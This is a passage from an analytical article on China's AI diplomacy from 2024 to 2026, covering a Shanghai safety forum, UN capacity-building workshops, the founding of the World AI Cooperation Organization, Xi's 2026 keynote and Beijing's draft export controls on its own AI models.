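Cai was more candid about China's weaknesses than a Chinese official would be. In her view, Chinese AI lacked creativity in breakthrough research and was about ten months behind the United States in the foundations of large language models. She also thought China had many technical partnerships abroad but little experience building international institutions, and no "rule-making communities" comparable to NATO or the Quad, the grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia. Ma objected to such alliances on principle, but Cai counted the lack of them among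 China's handicaps. She then praised China for not restricting cooperation to members, which is in some tension with her criticism, since clubs such as NATO get much of their cohesion from excluding others.

### The safety forum of 5 July

Foreign experts engaged far more closely with their Chinese counterparts at a side event, the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum, which Concordia AI hosted on 5 July. Concordia AI brought in speakers from North America, France, Britain and Singapore. The deputy secretary-general of Shanghai's government opened the forum and cited both the Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration.

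Much of the discussion was about whether anyone can tell if an AI system is safe. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, presented an international scientific report's interim findings on the shortcomings of current methods and called for agreed risk thresholds and early warnings. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, described how easily deliberate attacks defeat existing safeguards. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, wanted a "shared vocabulary" so that testers in different countries would mean the same thing by terms such as "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults). According to Concordia AI, Chinese specialists agreed that existing tests were inadequate.

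The participants had more varied ideas about institutions. Robert Trager of Oxford proposed international safety standards, with a reporting system to encourage countries to follow them. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of a Canadian think tank, preferred a framework convention, a treaty in which states accept general principles and add detailed protocols later. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted a central AI office at the UN. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president, argued that cooperation should not be left to states alone.

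Sheehan made the most modest proposal, which he called "safety in parallel" as opposed to "safety by agreement". He expected national leaders to have trouble agreeing on AI safety soon, so he wanted technical and policy experts in China and the United States to begin by comparing good practice. This might make a formal agreement easier later. In his article that August, he added a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations. A country can benefit when its enemy's weapons are safer. Sheehan admitted that AI safety had no comparable technology to share.

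Sheehan's approach, "safety in parallel", suits dangers that each government wants to avoid whatever the other does, such as a model that escapes its developers' control. It works less well against a race, because a government that slows down alone may fall behind and so has reason to wait for a promise from its rival. Sheehan's approach postpones that promise. Concordia AI's review of the year includes one sign that agreement was less remote than he feared. That November, the two governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but the commitment was narrow and did not limit the models that either country could build.

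Sheehan's proposal also does not address the restrictions Ma complained about, since American and Chinese experts could compare safety tests while every export control stayed in place. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) later wrote that Washington should walk away if Chinese officials wanted only to trade safety measures for looser chip controls. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University described China's interest differently at the forum, saying that China was open to working with every country on AI safety but wanted a place in the global discussions and would include others in its own.

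## From the speech to a new organisation, September 2024 to late 2026

Within two months of Ma's 2024 speech, Chinese officials began offering developing countries practical help with AI. By late 2026 China had run training courses, published two action plans and led the founding of an intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai. It had also drafted export controls on its own AI technology. These controls are awkward to reconcile with Ma's complaints about other governments.

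### Training and the capacity-building plan

China and the UN held a first workshop on AI capacity building in Shanghai in early September 2024. Ma, who spoke by video at the opening, called the workshop "a concrete follow-up" to the General Assembly resolution adopted that July. The programme included lectures on industrial uses and governance, site visits and meetings with business leaders. Ma said that the AI divide, the gap between countries that can build and use advanced AI and those that cannot, was making development more uneven. He did not repeat his attack on monopolies and alliances. A quarrel with Washington would have been out of place at the opening, in which António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also took part.

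At a summit in Beijing on 5 September, African governments welcomed the Initiative and joined China in opposing technological monopolies, according to Lingua Sinica's *Activity Type*, an entry on a website that tracks Chinese agreements abroad. China agreed to facilitate 20 digital infrastructure and transformation projects in Africa.

On 25 September 2024 China released its AI Capacity Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Exactly a year later Ma told a UN meeting that the plan had helped with healthcare, drug research, crop yields and early warning of disasters, "directly benefiting people's livelihoods worldwide". He named no project and gave no figures, so his claim is hard to check.

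China and Zambia started a "Group of Friends" on AI capacity building at the UN in December 2024. More than 70 countries and international organisations attended its second meeting in May 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025). The two governments had surveyed UN members on what they wanted from the group, and they planned regular policy exchanges.

Ma opened a second workshop that month, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and called China an "active advocate, promoter, and pioneer" of capacity building. The foreign ministry invited 37 people from 35 developing countries to the six-day workshop. A workshop of that size can introduce officials to each other and to Chinese companies, but it does little to relieve a national shortage of engineers or computing power. Concordia AI saw the workshops as an important part of China's effort but found few details of how the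 rest would work.

### Ma's speeches of July and September 2025

Ma returned to the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025 to explain two proposals. One was the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the conference released that day. The plan has 13 points, and Concordia AI found its safety measures detailed. They include emergency response, safety guidelines for open-source developers, exchange of information about threats, and shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. The Shanghai Declaration had only encouraged countries to set up their own testing.

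But the Action Plan has the same main weakness as the Declaration. China issued the plan in the conference's name and identified no government body to carry it out. Ma thanked "all countries for their contributions to its adoption" without saying which had contributed.

The other proposal was the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had announced that morning. Ma set it three goals:

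- to deepen cooperation on innovation, by "connecting supply with demand" and removing barriers to the movement of "production factors" between countries;
- to narrow the AI divide, by carrying out the General Assembly resolution and China's capacity-building plan;
- to coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards, and "gradually" build a governance framework with broad support.

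The first goal is largely commercial, since a platform that matches supply with demand would help Chinese companies find customers. The last goal could matter more over time, because common technical standards favour companies whose products already meet them, and China would be by far the largest AI producer in an organisation without the United States.

Ma promised that WAICO would support the UN as "the main channel in AI governance" and "complement" the work of its agencies. He had reason to promise this, because China had supported discussions within the UN on a new institution in the 2023 Initiative and was now proposing one outside it. Ma did not explain how WAICO and the UN would divide the work.

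He spoke again on 25 September in New York, at the launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all member states. He set out five principles, starting with sovereign equality. His language was closer to that of the 2024 speech than it had been in July.

| | Shanghai, July 2024 (Xinhua's report) | Shanghai, July 2025 (full text) | New York, September 2025 (full text) |
|---|---|---|---|
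| Right to AI | Every nation may develop and apply it equitably | No such right stated; developing countries should "benefit equally" | A right to AI development, whatever a country's "size, strength and wealth" |
| Developing countries' say | More "representation and influence" | Equality within WAICO | Greater "representation and voice" |
| Monopolies | Opposed | Not mentioned | AI must not become "an instrument of hegemony" |
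| Exclusive alliances | Opposed | Not mentioned; WAICO to be open and inclusive | Governance must not be left to "wealthy nations" |
| The UN | Not reported | Main channel | Main channel |

In July 2025 Ma criticised "unilateralism, hegemonism and protectionism" but did not connect them to AI. He was recruiting members for WAICO, which is probably why he was milder. Yin Hejun, the science minister, made the complaint about technological monopolies at the same meeting.

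The New York text gives some support to Xinhua's account of the earlier speech, because Ma again mentioned wealth. The Initiative's version of the phrase does not include wealth, so he probably added it himself. In New York he dropped "social system" and added a warning against "overstretching" national security.

On 1 September 2025, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India, affirmed that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use artificial intelligence", according to Lingua Sinica. This was the wording China preferred. The UN General Assembly, a much larger group, had accepted only "equal opportunities" the year before.

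### The founding of WAICO

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that upholds the purposes of the UN Charter. Its aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", which is close to Wang's summary of the Initiative in March 2024.

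Besides China, eleven of the founders are in Asia, ten in Africa, four in Latin America and three in Europe (Russia, Belarus and Serbia). Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa are among the founders, but no major Western economy joined.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, the state broadcaster CCTV reported: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Bangladesh decided to join "initially as an observer", according to *Bangladesh joins global AI body as WAICO observer* (2026), from its national news agency, BSS. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, one more than the total of the earlier signatories and these eight.

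That is a respectable start, but 143 countries had sponsored China's General Assembly resolution. Sponsoring a non-binding text requires almost nothing of a government, so the lower figure is the better guide to how many will commit themselves to a Chinese-led institution. Egypt and Nigeria, two of the resolution's original sponsors, were not among the 37 countries that signed in July. Thailand did not sign then either, although its leader came to the conference.

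Members have said little publicly about what they expect to gain. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that joining reflected the country's "growing commitment" to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Xinhua also quoted Indonesian minister Airlangga Hartarto, who called AI "the next chapter" in his country's cooperation with China. Lingua Sinica pointed out that Xinhua included no independent comment on the terms of Indonesia's involvement.

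China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, in the session covered by Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first member to do so, Xinhua reported. Guo still described WAICO as in preparation. He said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, but announced no projects, budget or opening date.

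Ma had presented the plan for WAICO in 2025, but he was less visible when it took shape. Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin, who ranks below him, spoke for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs at the High-Level Meeting on 18 July 2026. Representatives of around 80 countries and international organisations attended, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), compared with just over 30 at the ministerial meeting a year earlier. Liu also met several of the later signatories. Ma was still a vice foreign minister when he attended the G20 foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta on 30 and 31 October, according to *외교부 부부장 마차오쉬, G20 외교장관 회의 참석* (2026), from the Korean-language service of China's state broadcaster, CMG.

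### Xi's keynote

Xi Jinping spoke at the conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. He said AI should be a "symphony of global cooperation" and not one country's "solo performance", Ng and Chan reported. He also objected to governments "placing one's own security above that of other countries". Ma, a far less powerful official, had made essentially the same complaint in less polished language.

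Unlike Ma in 2024, Xi attached offers to it. He promised developing countries 5,000 AI training opportunities over five years and gave 30 countries access to a Chinese AI weather tool that provides early warnings. A thousand training places a year is a large increase on a workshop for 37 people, but spread evenly over about 130 developing countries, it is only about eight places each a year. The weather tool will be easier to judge, because observers can check whether a country has a working warning system.

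Xi also mentioned the possible loss of control over AI, a risk missing from Ma's reported remarks. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Chinese leaders had usually left safety to the end of their speeches, but Xi gave it prominence. She linked the change to the progress of Chinese models, which makes the dangers of frontier AI less remote for Beijing. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, was not sure that China's leaders shared foreign researchers' worries about AI systems with unintended goals. She noted that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology.

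*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Asia Society, 2026) describes conversations with Chinese specialists at the conference that support her caution. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators defined safety mainly as security and control of information. He found loss of control largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI companies, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention.

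### Welcome, doubt and the charge that WAICO is a bloc

Outside observers could see why poorer countries would join. Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst at the Institute of Regional Studies in Islamabad, wrote in Asia Times (2026) that many developing countries had watched American and Chinese companies compete over AI and had few ways to influence the rules. He thought an invitation to help write them was worth accepting, even from Beijing. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argued that Xi was addressing countries without leading AI companies, which make up most of the world, even if officials in Washington might dismiss his language about cultural diversity.

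Qazi wanted to see the training places, cooperation centres and technology transfers before giving China credit for closing the gap. Costigan doubted that Beijing would put equality and diversity ahead of its political preferences. She found it hard to imagine, for example, that Beijing would support the language model Taiwan is building on its own government data and minority languages to reduce its dependence on Chinese technology.

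Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to move the Global South onto Chinese AI products. She told DigiChina that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations had not done particularly well, but that this offer was more attractive than most. She wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before she was convinced. The nine members added by November did not change the organisation's political make-up much.

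George Chen of the Asia Group, whom Xinhua had quoted alongside Ma in 2024, called WAICO China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led framework on AI supply chains launched in late 2025. Pax Silica's signatories include Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel, India and the Philippines, none of which signed the WAICO agreement in July. If Chen is right, China organised its own group in response to an exclusive alliance of the kind Ma had condemned.

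Chinese officials can reply that anyone may join. Liu welcomed "all countries" to WAICO in July, and Guo repeated the invitation in November. On that basis WAICO is not exclusionary in Ma's sense, and Western countries' absence is at least partly their own choice. But an organisation can admit everyone and still serve its host's interests. The charge that WAICO is a bloc would be much stronger if it adopted standards that made it harder for members to buy American or European systems. It had published no standards by early November, so for now the charge rests on WAICO's membership and on what observers believe China intends.

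Graylin offered a competitive and a complementary reading of WAICO's relationship to the UN. In the competitive reading, China wants to set standards and create dependence before the UN produces anything binding. In the complementary reading, WAICO can work alongside the UN, because the Global Fund for AI that Guterres has proposed would pay for largely the same skills, data and affordable computing. Graylin thought the first reading was right about China's intentions and the second about WAICO's programme. He recommended that Western governments seek observer status and take part in technical work, since a boycott would leave the subject to China.

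There is evidence of demand for such a programme. The Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after the UN had received more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin and colleagues reported that governments gave priority to capacity building, while most non-government groups ranked safety first. That supports the complementary reading. However, Western observers would lend some legitimacy to any standards WAICO produced, and Graylin acknowledged the sceptics' view that WAICO gives Chinese standard-setting a "multilateral cover". His proposal makes most sense if observers can publish their objections.

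### China's controls on its own models

Free, downloadable models are probably the most useful thing China gives other countries in AI. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release "open-weight" models, which users can run and adapt on their own computers. In July 2026, eight days before the WAICO signing, Reuters reported that Chinese officials might restrict them. According to the report, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), the commerce ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Two of Reuters' sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones.

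The evidence for this was weak at first. The sources were anonymous, the ministry did not comment, and any limits might have applied only to future models. Nine days later Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI. Heads of Chinese AI companies told Graylin they faced no government pressure to close their models. Graylin thought they might not yet know of the policy, officials might disagree about it, or the planned restriction might be narrower than the reports implied.

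The government published a draft on 16 October. It proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) noted that the list also included chip design. The controls would apply when a company deploys abroad a model containing restricted technology, but not when foreign customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software use the model while it stays on the company's servers. A requirement to register some transfers in advance took effect on 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

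Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, gave the Chinese reply on 22 October. It announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. The account said AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

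The reply is a fair answer to the fear of a general ban. It is less reassuring for a country that wants independence, because a company can cut off an API at any time, whereas a downloaded model keeps working. Under the draft, Beijing would supervise access to downloadable models, which let other countries manage without China, but leave API access alone. In 2024 Ma had opposed monopolising "AI resources", which surely include advanced models.

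The Chinese draft, as reported, covers transfers of China's own technology, which any government may reasonably claim the right to control. Chinese officials can therefore still reasonably distinguish it from the American rules on sales by third countries, but in doing so they accept the principle behind many of the American restrictions. Graylin had reported that summer that sceptics warned Beijing might adopt the "same playbook" it condemned, and by October Beijing had drafted similar restrictions.
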